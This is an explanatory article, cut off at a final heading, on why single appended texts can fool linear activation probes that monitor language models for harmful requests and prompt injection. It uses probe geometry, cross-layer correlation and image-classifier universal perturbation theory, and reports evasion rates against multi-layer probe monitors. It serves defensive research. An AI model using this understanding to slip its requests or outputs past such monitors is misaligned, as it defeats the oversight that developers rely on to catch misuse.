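# What universal evasion inputs reveal about how language models represent harm

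## Activations, probes and inputs that fool them

A universal evasion input is a fixed piece of text that, when appended to most harmful requests, makes the detectors attached to a language model classify those requests as harmless. These detectors use the numbers that the model computes while it processes a request, and they rely on harmful and harmless requests producing different numbers. The two kinds of request occupy different regions of a space with thousands of dimensions, and a detector is a border between those regions. Most people who study evasion inputs do so for security, but the inputs are also evidence about the space. If a single text can move most harmful requests across the border, then something about the regions or the border's position makes that possible.

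### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model starts by cutting its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looking up a list of numbers, a vector, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A mid-sized model might have a few dozen layers and vectors of about four thousand numbers. Inside each layer an attention module moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the internal workings of neural networks, write the outcome of layer ℓ as a sum, which in simplified form is:

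h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + attention output(ℓ) + MLP output(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the vector for a token after layer ℓ. Expanding the formula shows that h(ℓ) is the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all the attention modules and MLPs up to that point. This running sum, one for each token, is the residual stream. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains that the name comes from each layer adding to its input instead of replacing it. An activation is the stream's vector for one token at one layer, and the detectors take activations as input.

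An attention module processing a token reads only from that token and earlier ones, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes in its account of the architecture. Appending text to a request therefore leaves the activations over the request itself unchanged. The added text can affect only the activations over its own tokens and those that follow, including the first tokens of the model's reply.

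### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property of the input, such as harmfulness, from activations. The simplest and commonest kind is linear:

score = w · h + b

In this formula, h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the probe flags the input.

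Suppose an activation had two numbers instead of four thousand, with w = (3, 4), b = −5 and a threshold of zero. A request with the activation (3, 2) scores 9 + 8 − 5 = 12, so the probe flags it. The margin, which is the activation's distance from the threshold along w, measures how secure that decision is. The score alone doesn't, because doubling w and b would double every score without changing any decision. The margin is the score minus the threshold, divided by the length of w, which gives 12 / 5 = 2.4. Moving the activation 2.4 units directly against w would therefore put it on the threshold, while moving it at right angles to w wouldn't change the score. In general, a change δ in the activation changes the score by w · δ, so only the part of δ along w affects the score.

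*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure for finding w and b at Google DeepMind. Researchers run prompts labelled as attack or harmless through the model and save the activations from a layer near the middle. An optimiser then adjusts w and b until the probe's scores, converted to probabilities between 0 and 1, match the labels as closely as possible. Afterwards, the researchers use other prompts to set the threshold, weighing missed attacks against false alarms, with most of the weight on false alarms.

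An even simpler method is to average the activations of each group and subtract one average from the other. Applied to harmful and harmless requests, this gives the "refusal direction", which controls whether a model refuses. According to Barez and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues used the method in 2024 on "sleeper agents", models with a hidden bad behaviour that a trigger sets off. The two groups could simply contain the same question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one group and "no" in the other. Triggered inputs almost always scored higher than ordinary ones along the resulting direction (an AUC above 99 percent). MacDiarmid and colleagues thought this worked because the activations for triggered and ordinary inputs lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. If the activations for harmful and harmless requests were also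 that far apart, harmful requests would probably be hard to disguise.

Barez and colleagues stress that a probe's high accuracy on a test set shows only that the information is present in the activations. The model may never use it. Or the probe may have learned to detect something that merely accompanies the property in the training data, such as a certain vocabulary, and will fail on inputs where the two don't occur together.

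A monitor must also produce a single verdict on a request that contains many tokens. The token or tokens whose activations a probe reads are called its readout position, and designers choose it in different ways. Some probes read only the last token. Others average their scores over the whole text, take the maximum, or learn how much weight to give each token. Kramár and colleagues found that taking the maximum works better than averaging on long documents, where a few harmful lines barely change the average over thousands of harmless ones.

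How a probe combines token scores determines whether appended text can lower its overall score. Appended text does not change the activations over the original request, so if a probe scores each token separately and takes the maximum, the added text can raise the result but not lower it. An average can fall, and a last-token score can move in either direction because the last token is now a different one. Taking the maximum helps only if some token in the request already scored above the threshold, and a longer text creates more chances for a false alarm.

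### Probes as monitors

Probes began as research tools but, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), are now used in production to monitor for misuse. The main reason is that they need little computation. A developer could have a second language model read all the traffic to catch harmful requests, but that takes far more computation than a probe, which uses activations the main model has already computed. In an example from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the main model has 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, and a linear probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate model with four billion parameters, small by current standards, needs about eight billion.

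As monitors, Kramár and colleagues' best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and the team's findings shaped the probes Google now runs on Gemini. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested a small recurrent probe, which keeps a running memory of the conversation and is therefore not linear. On computer-security tasks, it caught 93.1 percent of the harmful passages, compared with 72.7 percent for a language model reading the text, and slowed the monitored model's output by 0.6 percent.

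Developers usually use a probe as the first of several checks. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic, a linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5 percent of the traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05 percent. Anthropic describes the same arrangement for detecting cyber misuse in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.

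Besides needing little compute, probes seemed likely to be hard to fool. Anthropic wrote in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, an account of the system for general readers, that an attacker can trick the model's final output but that "it's much harder to manipulate its internal representations". Testing gives this some support. Testers spent an estimated 1,700 hours attacking the full system and found one serious weakness, although that result is for the probe and the larger classifier together. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* reports that the accidental numerical noise from running a model at a different batch size or precision is harmless to probes that read the prompt, because the noise is small and has no systematic direction. Kramár and colleagues were less hopeful about deliberate attacks, and found that their improved probes did not much reduce the success of attackers who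 adapt to the monitor.

### One text, five layers

In *Bypassing Prompt Injection Detectors through Evasive Injections*, Jahed and Alouani (2026) tested two small open models and found that a single appended text could make the probes at all five monitored layers classify test inputs as clean. This worked on 93.91 percent of inputs for Phi-3 3.8B and 99.63 percent for Llama-3 8B.

Without the text, all five Llama-3 probes missed the same input only 0.17 percent of the time. The probe at the lowest layer was weak, recognising 57 percent of the bad inputs on Phi-3 and 65 percent on Llama-3, so it is fairer to describe the result as four competent detectors failing together. The probes detected instructions planted in a document for the model to read, some of them harmless, rather than harm itself. Probes for harmfulness have the same form and use the same kind of activation, so the result is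 relevant to them, but applying it to them is an inference.

When Jahed and Alouani retrained the Phi-3 detectors on inputs with such texts attached, the detectors recognised 80 to 100 percent of inputs carrying texts that were not in the training data. The retrained detectors may be using evidence of a planted instruction that was in the activations all along, or they may simply have learned to recognise the appended texts. The published tests cannot distinguish these explanations because they attach the texts only to bad inputs.

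Changing the text, changing an activation directly and changing what the model does are separate things, and they are easy to confuse when interpreting results like these.

Someone who changes the text controls only the tokens. The model turns those tokens into activations, and there may be large parts of activation space that no text ever reaches. A researcher with access to the running model can add any vector δ to an activation, including the one that lowers a probe's score fastest. Much of the evidence about the geometry of harm comes from this second kind of experiment because it is much easier to control, but that evidence can mislead. Jahed and Alouani also trained detectors on activations that they had shifted directly, then tested them on activations from real appended texts. When all five probes had to be right, these detectors recognised between 1 and 49 percent of the inputs,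 depending on the text, and they misread most clean inputs as well. The artificial shifts did not closely reproduce the effect of the real texts on the activations.

A text that changes a probe's reading may or may not change the model's answer. Jahed and Alouani looked at this only informally, and the two models differed. Llama-3 answered much as it had before, even though the probes' readings had changed. Phi-3 mostly didn't answer the user's question and wrote about words in the appended text instead. So it isn't obvious that Phi-3's probes were simply wrong when they stopped detecting a planted instruction, since the model had in many cases stopped following one.

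### Three explanations

Three hypotheses could explain why one text works on thousands of different inputs and at several layers at once. First, the probe's decision may depend on a few directions shared across inputs, so that a shift along them moves almost any input across the decision boundary, as happens with the universal perturbations that fool image classifiers. Second, the harm signal may survive the appended text, but the probe misses it because it is applied to the wrong tokens or measures the wrong direction. Third, almost every harmful state may have harmless-looking states near it in so many directions that a text can reach one by chance.

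These explanations can overlap, and two questions help most in telling them apart. The first is what the "benign" direction is. The term refers to a direction in which moving any activation eventually makes it read as harmless. A single linear probe trivially has one, directly opposite to its weight vector w. It is an empirical question whether the model itself has such a direction, one that is the same for most requests and plays some role in how the model handles them. The term quite possibly describes only the probe.

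The other question is how wide the gap is between harmful and harmless representations. Answering it requires comparing the margin with how far text can move an activation along the probe's direction. The margin of 2.4 in the two-number example is wide if appended texts typically shift the activation by 0.1 along w, but very narrow if they shift it by 10.

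## Why one input can change the reading at every layer

A linear probe is easy to fool on many inputs at once, for a reason that applies to any linear classifier. Its decision boundary is the set of activations where its score equals its threshold. Because the score is a weighted sum, that boundary is flat, which means it is a straight line when activations have two numbers, a plane when they have three, and the equivalent of a plane in thousands of dimensions. The shortest way across a flat boundary is in the same direction from every starting point on the same side. That direction is at right angles to the boundary and is called its normal vector. For a linear probe, it is given by the weight vector w. *NeuroBreak* (2025) fits a harmfulness probe at each layer of a model and uses the probe's normal vector as that layer's "harmfulness vector".

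Suppose three harmful requests have margins of 1, 2.4 and 4. Moving each activation 4.1 units directly against w takes all three across the boundary. The same shift works on any request with a margin below 4.1, so a shift longer than every margin evades the probe on every input. A universal shift is therefore expected for a single linear probe. If the boundary were curved, its normal vector would vary from place to place, and a shift that carried one activation straight across might carry another along the surface. Finding one shift that worked on every input would then be evidence about the boundary's shape.

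Training can produce this kind of shift. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers further trained a version of Llama 3 8B so that a fixed linear probe would classify its answers as harmless. Over the first five training steps, both harmless and harmful activations moved in the direction opposite to w, and the harmful ones crossed the probe's boundary. The two groups stayed separable, so a boundary that moved with them would still have distinguished them.

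### The same shift on different prompts

The model computes the effect of an appended text anew for each prompt, so the text doesn't automatically shift every input in the same way, unlike a vector added directly to the activations. Yet it causes nearly the same shift on thousands of prompts, and at many layers, which needs explaining.

Let s(ℓ, x) stand for the change in the margin at layer ℓ when the text follows prompt x. It splits into two parts:

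s(ℓ, x) = μ(ℓ) + ε(ℓ, x)

Here μ(ℓ) is the average change over all prompts, and ε(ℓ, x) is how much prompt x departs from that average. A text works on most prompts at layer ℓ if μ(ℓ) is negative and larger in magnitude than the typical margin, and the departures are small.

The same split matters for steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour and often compute as an average over many prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures the cosine of the angle between each prompt's own shift and the average shift. A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite. This check is stricter than necessary for a probe, because only the part of a shift along w changes the probe's score. For example, two equally long shifts that lie 45 degrees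 to either side of −w are at right angles to each other, but they lower the score by the same amount.

Some invented numbers show how the two parts combine. Suppose the margins of harmful requests follow a bell curve with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, so the probe misses about one request in 700. An appended text changes the margin by −5 on average, also with a standard deviation of 1, and the change is independent of the original margin. The new margins average −2, with a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and therefore a standard deviation of about 1.41. The threshold is now 2 / 1.41 = 1.41 standard deviations above the average. About 92 percent of a bell curve lies below that point, so the probe misses about 92 percent of harmful requests when the text is appended.

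The change may well depend on the original margin, contrary to the earlier assumption. That assumption fits a text that shifts every activation in a similar way. But the appended tokens are the same for every prompt, and if the token that the probe reads attends mostly to them, its activation will end up in much the same place whatever the request was. A request that started far inside the harmful region then moves further than one that started near the border. If the change and the original margin have a correlation of −0.5, the variance of the new margins falls from 2 to 1, and the text evades the probe on about 98 percent of requests instead of 92.

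A high success rate is consistent with both a common push and a common destination. A researcher could tell them apart by plotting each request's margin with the input against its margin without it. After a common push, the requests that the probe still catches are mostly those that started with the widest margins, whereas after a move to a common destination, the original margin predicts little or nothing. The difference matters because only a common push suggests a "benign" direction along which any activation could be moved.

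### From one layer to five

If probes at five layers all have the numbers from the example, each one fails on 92 percent of requests. If the layers were independent, all five probes would fail together on 0.92⁵, or about 66 percent, of requests. If the layers were perfectly correlated, the probes would all fail on the same requests, and the joint rate would be 92 percent. A correlation of 0.5 between the new margins at every pair of layers gives a joint rate of about 76 percent, and a correlation of 0.8 gives about 83 percent.

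Comparing the joint rate with the product of the single-layer rates thus shows how much independent evidence the layers hold. For two detectors, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation:

joint rate = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detectors' individual failure rates, and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, with each outcome recorded as failure or not. If each detector fails on 92 percent of inputs, the rate at which both fail on the same input ranges from 85 percent at ρ = 0 to 92 percent at ρ = 1.

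When a text evades the probes almost every time, the joint failure rate shows almost nothing about whether they fail independently. Jahed and Alouani measured a joint rate of 93.91 percent on Phi-3. Five independent probes that each failed on 98.8 percent of inputs would produce that rate, and so would five perfectly correlated probes that each failed on 93.91 percent. The range is narrower still on Llama-3, where the joint rate was 99.63 percent. Each probe must have failed at least that often, and independent probes with such rates would all fail together on at least 98.2 percent of inputs. Texts that work about half the time would be far more informative, because five independent probes would then fail together on about 3 percent of inputs and five perfectly correlated probes on 50 percent.

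A high joint failure rate doesn't require correlation between layers. If the average change in the example were −7 at each layer instead of −5, each probe would fail on 99.8 percent of requests, and five independent probes would fail together on nearly 99 percent. An explanation of why a text works at five layers therefore has to cover why the average change is strongly negative at all of them and, if the departures from the average are correlated, why they are.

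When layers do fail together, the appended text may not be the cause. Some requests are already close to being classified as harmless at every layer, so any modest change will tip the classification at all layers at once. Alotaibi and Ahmed found a strong effect of this kind among seven safeguards around the model Vicuna-7B, two of them linear probes at different depths. They tested each safeguard separately on the same 100 harmful requests and correlated the lists of requests that got through. The two probes had the highest correlation of any pair, 0.646. But two independent runs with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.620, because the model complies with some requests much more readily than with others. Adjusting for this difference between requests reduced the average correlation from 0.585 to 0.171 across the fifteen pairs that did not include a separate guard model.

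Alotaibi and Ahmed used different inputs against each safeguard, so their figures are not joint rates for a single text, but the warning still applies to that case. To find out how a text affects several layers, researchers should correlate the changes in margin it causes on each prompt, not just the probes' final classifications.

### What the layers have in common

The residual stream is the most obvious reason for layers to agree. Because it is a running sum, a shift δ that a text causes at layer 10 is still part of the activation at layer 20, along with any differences the text makes to the outputs of the layers in between. Each of those outputs is small compared with the sum. *Deja Vu* (2023) found that, in the OPT family of models, the cosine between the running sum before and after a module's addition was close to 1, because the sum was much longer than the vector added to it. The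 addition was large only in the first layer. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reported cosines above 0.95 between adjacent layers in some groups of late layers.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.95 still differ by a component at right angles that is 31 percent as long as the activation, so the part that a probe reads can still change a lot. The high cosine may also come largely from a component that all activations share, whether the input is harmful or harmless, and that no probe uses.

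Even if δ survives intact, it lowers a later probe's score only to the extent that it points against that probe's weight vector. Suppose the text shifts an activation by 5 units directly against the probe at layer 10. If the probe at layer 20 has a cosine of 0.8 with the one at layer 10, the same shift lowers the margin at layer 20 by 4 units. If the cosine is 0.5, the margin falls by only 2.5 units, which is not enough to overcome an average margin of 3. Several groups have measured the angle between probe directions at different layers, though mostly for properties other than harm.

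The highest values come from *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026). The team trained probes on Gemma-3-27B to predict which of two tasks the model would choose. Any two probes from layers 29 to 59 had a cosine of at least 0.5, and neighbouring ones had at least 0.8. Probes from layers 2 to 17 were nearly orthogonal to this late group. Probes trained on one late layer predicted choices almost as well on other late layers, but early probes did poorly on late layers and late probes did poorly on early ones.

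Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, found much more rotation. For 17 concepts in 29 models, Henry computed each concept's direction at every layer as a difference between two averages, the same method used to find the refusal direction. Henry then divided the layers into zones around each depth at which texts with and without the concept were best separated. The cosine between a concept's directions at the first and last layers of a zone averaged 0.285, against a noise floor of 0.970 for the method. The direction changed less across the single step out of a zone, where the cosine averaged 0.828, excluding zones that end at the model's last layer because no layer follows them.

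Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, report an even faster decline. They built directions for risk-taking in four models of seven or eight billion parameters. The cosine between versions of the same direction was about 0.5 at two layers apart and near chance at eight. One direction was an exception, with a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 across 14 to 16 layers. They built it by averaging activations over the model's own responses, while most of the others came from the last token of a prompt, so how a direction is built may matter as much as which model it comes from.

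A cosine of at least 0.5 across thirty layers is hard to reconcile with one near chance after eight, and the three teams used different models, concepts and methods. Still, closely spaced probes in the later part of a model probably share much of their direction, while an early and a late probe probably share little. Two random directions in a space with four thousand dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.01, so even Henry's low value of 0.285 suggests that the directions are related.

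*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) gives one indication of how much a given angle matters in practice. It tests probes for harmful requests, taken from four base models, on later models derived from them. The safety direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees (a cosine of 0.82), but the probes kept a similar AUC. The comparison was between models, not layers, but it suggests that probes with a cosine of around 0.8 measure much the same thing.

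Probes at different layers may read the same information even if they are at right angles to each other, because a model can encode that information along different directions at different depths. Kocielnik and colleagues found that each of their directions rotated with depth. At every layer they tested, the directions that influenced the model's self-descriptions stayed nearly at right angles to those that influenced its choices. If appended text disrupts the early processing that all later layers depend on, the readings of all later probes will change, even if the probes use different directions.

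Right angles between probes also offer little geometric protection. Suppose five probe directions are all at right angles, and the stream carries an early shift forward unchanged. To lower every margin by 5 units, the shift must be about 11.2 units long. That is √5 times, rather than five times, the 5 units needed if all five directions coincided. Whether a text can produce a shift that long has to be tested.

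Probes at different layers also agree because they learn from the same examples. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), researchers trained probes to detect sabotage and deception. As is typical, they fitted a separate linear probe at each of six depths, from 30 to 90 percent of the way through the model, using the same transcripts and labels each time. All six probes can therefore pick up the same accidental cue in the wording, and a text that removes or masks that cue will affect them all.

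Probes for harmful requests seem to rely partly on wording. The probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Alotaibi and Ahmed's early-layer probe distinguished two collections of harmless prompts better than it distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. Part of what such probes share therefore comes more from the training data than from how the model represents harm.

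### Evidence that layers differ

Probes work better when they read more than one layer, so the layers are not perfectly correlated. Cunningham and colleagues trained linear probes on different numbers of layers of Claude Sonnet 4 and tested them on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set each probe's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1 percent of ordinary conversations. About 1.4 percent of the attempts succeeded against the probe that read every layer, and every probe that read fewer layers did worse.

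This is good evidence that the layers do not all hold the same information, but it is limited evidence about a universal text. The set of attempts was fixed, so nobody had fitted the inputs to the all-layer probe. That probe also read all the layers' activations joined into a single vector, which means it could use one layer to correct another, for instance by subtracting a component related to the topic rather than to harm. Such a probe can therefore do better than single-layer probes even when those probes make most of their mistakes on the same inputs.

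Cunningham and colleagues also compared how different detectors ranked the attempts. Their probe agreed less with a separate language model trained as a classifier than two such classifiers agreed with each other, even though the training data came from the same source. So shared training data does not by itself make detectors fail together. Whether they read the same thing seems to matter more, and five probes on one residual stream share more in that respect than a probe and a separate model do.

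Adding layers helps less when a single layer already performs well. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) combined the margins from all layers and reached an average AUC of 0.955, compared with 0.941 for the best single layer, although the gain was larger at thresholds that allow few false alarms. Two fully independent layers, each with an AUC of 0.941, would together reach about 0.986 if their scores followed bell curves of equal width. Mislabelled prompts may have lowered the measured AUC, but on ordinary inputs the extra layers appear to add much less than independent ones would.

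The clearest case of layers failing separately comes from an image classifier, ResNet152. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) attached a linear probe to each layer and made small changes to the pixels of test images so that the network misclassified them. The probes at nearly all earlier layers still classified the images correctly, and the wrong class became more probable only in the last few layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan then aimed the changes at one layer's probe at a time. That probe's accuracy fell to zero, but the damage stayed mostly in the same part of the network. Changes aimed at an early layer had little effect on the middle and late layers, and changes aimed at a late layer had little effect on the early ones.

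ResNet152 has residual connections too, so carrying earlier results forward does not force all layers to fail together. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed combining the layers' predictions as a defence. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) later showed that this gave less protection against changes designed to fool the layers themselves.

Appended text probably makes joint failure more likely than those pixel changes do. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's changes were small, so the early layers still received nearly the original image. When text is appended, a last-token probe reads a new position at every layer, so even the early layers no longer show the original input, at least at that position.

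Even so, the same text can have different effects at different depths. When Alotaibi and Ahmed appended a fixed text to every request, both of their probes detected far fewer requests on Vicuna-7B. On Llama-2, which refuses harmful requests more readily, the early-layer probe no longer detected any, while the middle-layer probe was almost unaffected.

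## The case for a few shared directions, from image classifiers

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found that a single shift can carry many different images across a neural network classifier's decision boundary, and that this shift can be almost too small to see. Because the boundary is curved, such a shift is not guaranteed to exist. The first hypothesis, that a classifier's decisions depend on a few directions that most inputs share, comes from their explanation.

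They treat an image as a list x of pixel values and add the same list v to every image. For given limits ξ and δ, v is a universal perturbation if

‖v‖ ≤ ξ

P(label of x + v ≠ label of x) ≥ 1 − δ

The first condition limits the length of v to ξ. The second requires v to change the classifier's label for a randomly drawn natural image x with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.2, for example, v must change the labels of at least 80 percent of images.

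In the paper's main comparison, ξ was 2000, which made v about 4 percent as long as the average test image, whose length was about 50,000. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and a vector of length 2000 spread evenly over them changes each by about 5 on a scale from 0 to 255. On the network CaffeNet, a universal perturbation of this length changed about 85 percent of the labels, while random vectors of the same length changed only 10 percent. On five other networks, universal perturbations changed between 82 and 90 percent of the labels.

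The team measured these rates on new images, not the ones used to fit the perturbations. On GoogLeNet, a perturbation fitted to 500 images, fewer than the dataset's 1,000 categories, still changed more than 30 percent of labels on new images. Perturbations also worked across networks to some extent. One fitted to VGG-19 changed more than half of the labels on each of the other five networks. The perturbations therefore exploit something that many images have in common and that different networks at least partly share.

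### Normal vectors that share a subspace

The gap between 85 and 10 percent needs a geometric explanation. A random vector in d dimensions has only about 1/√d of its length along any given direction. To cross a nearby boundary, it must be about √d times as long as the shortest route, and for a 224 by 224 colour image √d is about 388. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that random noise would need a length of about 20,000 to change most labels, ten times the length of their universal perturbation. They argued that if the boundary's orientations near different images were unrelated, the best universal perturbation would need to be about as long as the random noise that changes most labels.

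To examine the orientations directly, they took the shortest change r(x) that altered each image's label. This change meets the boundary at right angles, so it gives the normal vector of the boundary near that image. They scaled each one to length 1 and placed them side by side as the columns of a matrix:

N = [ r(x₁)/‖r(x₁)‖ … r(xₙ)/‖r(xₙ)‖ ]

The singular values of N measure how the columns are spread over directions. The largest belongs to the direction that the columns have most in common, the next to the most common direction at right angles to it, and so on. For a linear classifier with two labels, every column lies along the same line, so only one singular value is above zero. CaffeNet's singular values declined quickly, whereas columns pointing in random directions would give a slow decline. Most of the normals therefore lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image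 has.

The team then drew a random vector of length 2000 from the subspace spanned by the top 100 singular directions and added it to images they had not used to build the matrix. It changed nearly 38 percent of the labels, compared with 10 percent for a random vector from the whole space. Restricting the choice to 100 of roughly 150,000 dimensions almost quadrupled the effect without further fitting, although the rate was still well below 85 percent.

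### If the boundary is flat

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, turned the idea of shared normals into a theorem. They set the distance from every image to the boundary at 1, so that all lengths are multiples of that distance. They also assumed that the boundary near each image is flat and that the normals lie close to a subspace of m dimensions. The symbol ξ has a new meaning here. It is no longer a limit on length but a measure of how far the normals stray from the subspace: the part of each normal that lies inside has a length of at least 1 − ξ. Under these assumptions, there is a vector v that changes the labels of at least a fraction 1 − δ of images when it is either added or subtracted, and its length satisfies

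‖v‖ ≤ √(em) / (δ(1 − ξ))

where e is about 2.718.

The proof uses a vector v drawn at random from the subspace. A random vector in m dimensions has about 1/√m of its length along any given normal in the subspace, so a vector several times longer than √m will cross most of the boundaries in one direction or the other. The fraction of labels changed, averaged over all choices of v, is at least 1 − δ. Some v must therefore change at least that fraction of labels, and this v is the universal direction.

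Suppose the normals lie within 100 dimensions (m = 100 and ξ = 0) and we want to change 80 percent of labels (δ = 0.2). The bound is then 16.5 / 0.2, or about 82 times the distance to the boundary. Random noise would have to be on the order of 388 times that distance. If the normals spanned 1,000 dimensions, the bound would rise to about 261 times the distance, and most of the advantage over random noise would disappear.

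In the CaffeNet experiment, if random noise needs a length of 20,000 and this is 388 times the distance to the boundary, then that distance is about 50. The universal perturbation, with a length of 2,000, was therefore about 40 times the distance, or half of what the bound allows for m = 100.

The flat model also gives roughly the right answer for the random vector from the top 100 directions. The vector's component along any given normal in the subspace varies around zero with a standard deviation of 2000 / √100 = 200. It exceeds the 50 needed to cross the boundary for about 40 percent of images, close to the measured 38 percent. This match is limited evidence that the normals lie in the subspace, because the model would still predict about 31 percent if only half of each normal's length lay there. The distances to the boundary must also vary a lot between images. If they were all 50, a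 random vector of length 2000 from the whole space would change almost no labels, but it changes 10 percent of them.

A more serious limitation is that the flat theorem allows v to be added or subtracted. A random v points towards a flat boundary for half of the images and away from it for the rest, so adding it can change at most 50 percent of labels on average, however long it is. A carefully chosen v can do better if most normals point partly in the same direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues thought the flat model was insufficient for deep networks. For a linear classifier with L labels, the normals span only L − 1 dimensions, but in deep networks the subspace typically has more dimensions than there are labels. The bound is then too large to explain why such short perturbations work.

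In *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) later derived related bounds on how often a perturbation restricted to a given subspace can change the label, for a wide class of classifiers with two labels. A universal perturbation is the case where the subspace has one dimension. How often the label can change depends on how well the subspace aligns with the directions in which the classifier's output changes fastest, and on each input's margin, which they define as the output divided by the length of its gradient. For a linear probe with its threshold at zero, the gradient is w, so this is the same margin as in the example with two numbers.

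### If the boundary is curved

The second theorem concerns boundaries that bend around the images, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call positive curvature. If an image lies 1 unit from a flat boundary, no step parallel to the boundary will cross it. If the boundary is instead a circle 100 units across, with the image 1 unit inside the edge, a step in the same sideways direction crosses it after √99, or about 10, units, whether it goes left or right. If the boundaries around many images bend along the same sideways direction, a single vector can cross all of them, even if their normals point in unrelated directions.

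The theorem assumes a subspace of m dimensions in which the boundary curves around almost every image. More precisely, for almost every image, a random direction in the subspace has a curvature of at least κ with a probability of at least 1 − β. There is then a single vector v that changes the labels of at least a fraction 1 − δ − β of images when added, with

‖v‖ ≤ √(2 ln(2/δ) / m) / κ + 1/√κ

The second term is the length of the sideways step, which is 10 for the circle in the example (κ = 0.01). The first term accounts for v possibly pointing partly away from the boundary. It shrinks as m grows, because a random vector in a larger subspace has less of its length along any one normal. In the flat model, a larger subspace makes the bound worse, because only movement along the normals crosses the boundary.

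With κ = 0.01, m = 100 and δ = 0.2, the bound is about 21 + 10 = 31 times the distance to the boundary, compared with 82 in the flat model. The value of κ is invented, and the comparison depends heavily on it. The bound would be about 5 if κ were 0.1, and about 246, three times the flat bound, if κ were 0.001. Strong curvature along shared directions therefore allows much shorter perturbations, while slight curvature doesn't help.

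Real networks do seem to have a few strongly curved directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues plotted cross-sections of the boundary along universal perturbations, which they had obtained earlier without using curvature. The boundary curved sharply along these perturbations but was nearly flat along random directions. *The Robustness of Deep Networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017), an overview of this research, says more generally that the boundary curves strongly along a small number of directions and hardly at all along most others.

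The best evidence for the curved model comes from LeNet, a small network trained to sort 32-by-32-pixel images into ten categories. The team used 100 images to find a subspace in which the boundary was, on average, most curved. They then drew random vectors from it, each a fifth as long as the random noise needed to change most labels. These vectors changed nearly 85 percent of the labels on new images, more than random vectors from the subspace of normals did.

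A rate of 85 percent is well above the 50 percent that random vectors can average against one flat boundary per image. It could also arise if each image lay between two flat boundaries facing each other, but the effect would be much the same in practice, since the region would still be narrow in both directions along that line. It is unclear whether the result holds for large networks, because the team ran this test only on LeNet.

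### Where the perturbed images end up

Universal perturbations push images toward some labels more often than others. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a diagram for GoogLeNet with an arrow from each category to the label that most of its images received after the perturbation. The diagram split into separate groups, and within each group most arrows led to the same label. The team had not specified these "dominant labels" when fitting the perturbation. They suggested that the labels occupy large regions of image space, which would make them easy to reach from many different images.

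Fawzi and colleagues report some support for this. Random points in image space, at the typical length of a natural image, also receive one of the dominant labels. They compare the regions with these labels to "oceans" and note that which labels dominate depends on the classifier, not on what the objects in the category look like.

Images that receive the same label may still be far apart inside the network, so dominant labels alone don't show whether a perturbation moves images in the same direction or to the same place. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, measured entropy at each of the network's intermediate layers. Entropy is high when activity is spread over many units and low when a few units dominate. Perturbed and ordinary images had similar entropy in the early layers, but in the deep layers the perturbed images had much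 lower entropy, close to that of the perturbation when the network received it alone.

This suggests that the perturbation increasingly dominates in later layers, which would bring different images closer to a common representation. But entropy is only one number per layer, and two activations with the same entropy can point in quite different directions. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, had already reached a similar conclusion from the networks' outputs. They found that universal perturbations contained the dominant features and images behaved like noise. This leaves open whether those features mean anything.

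### Why retraining helped little

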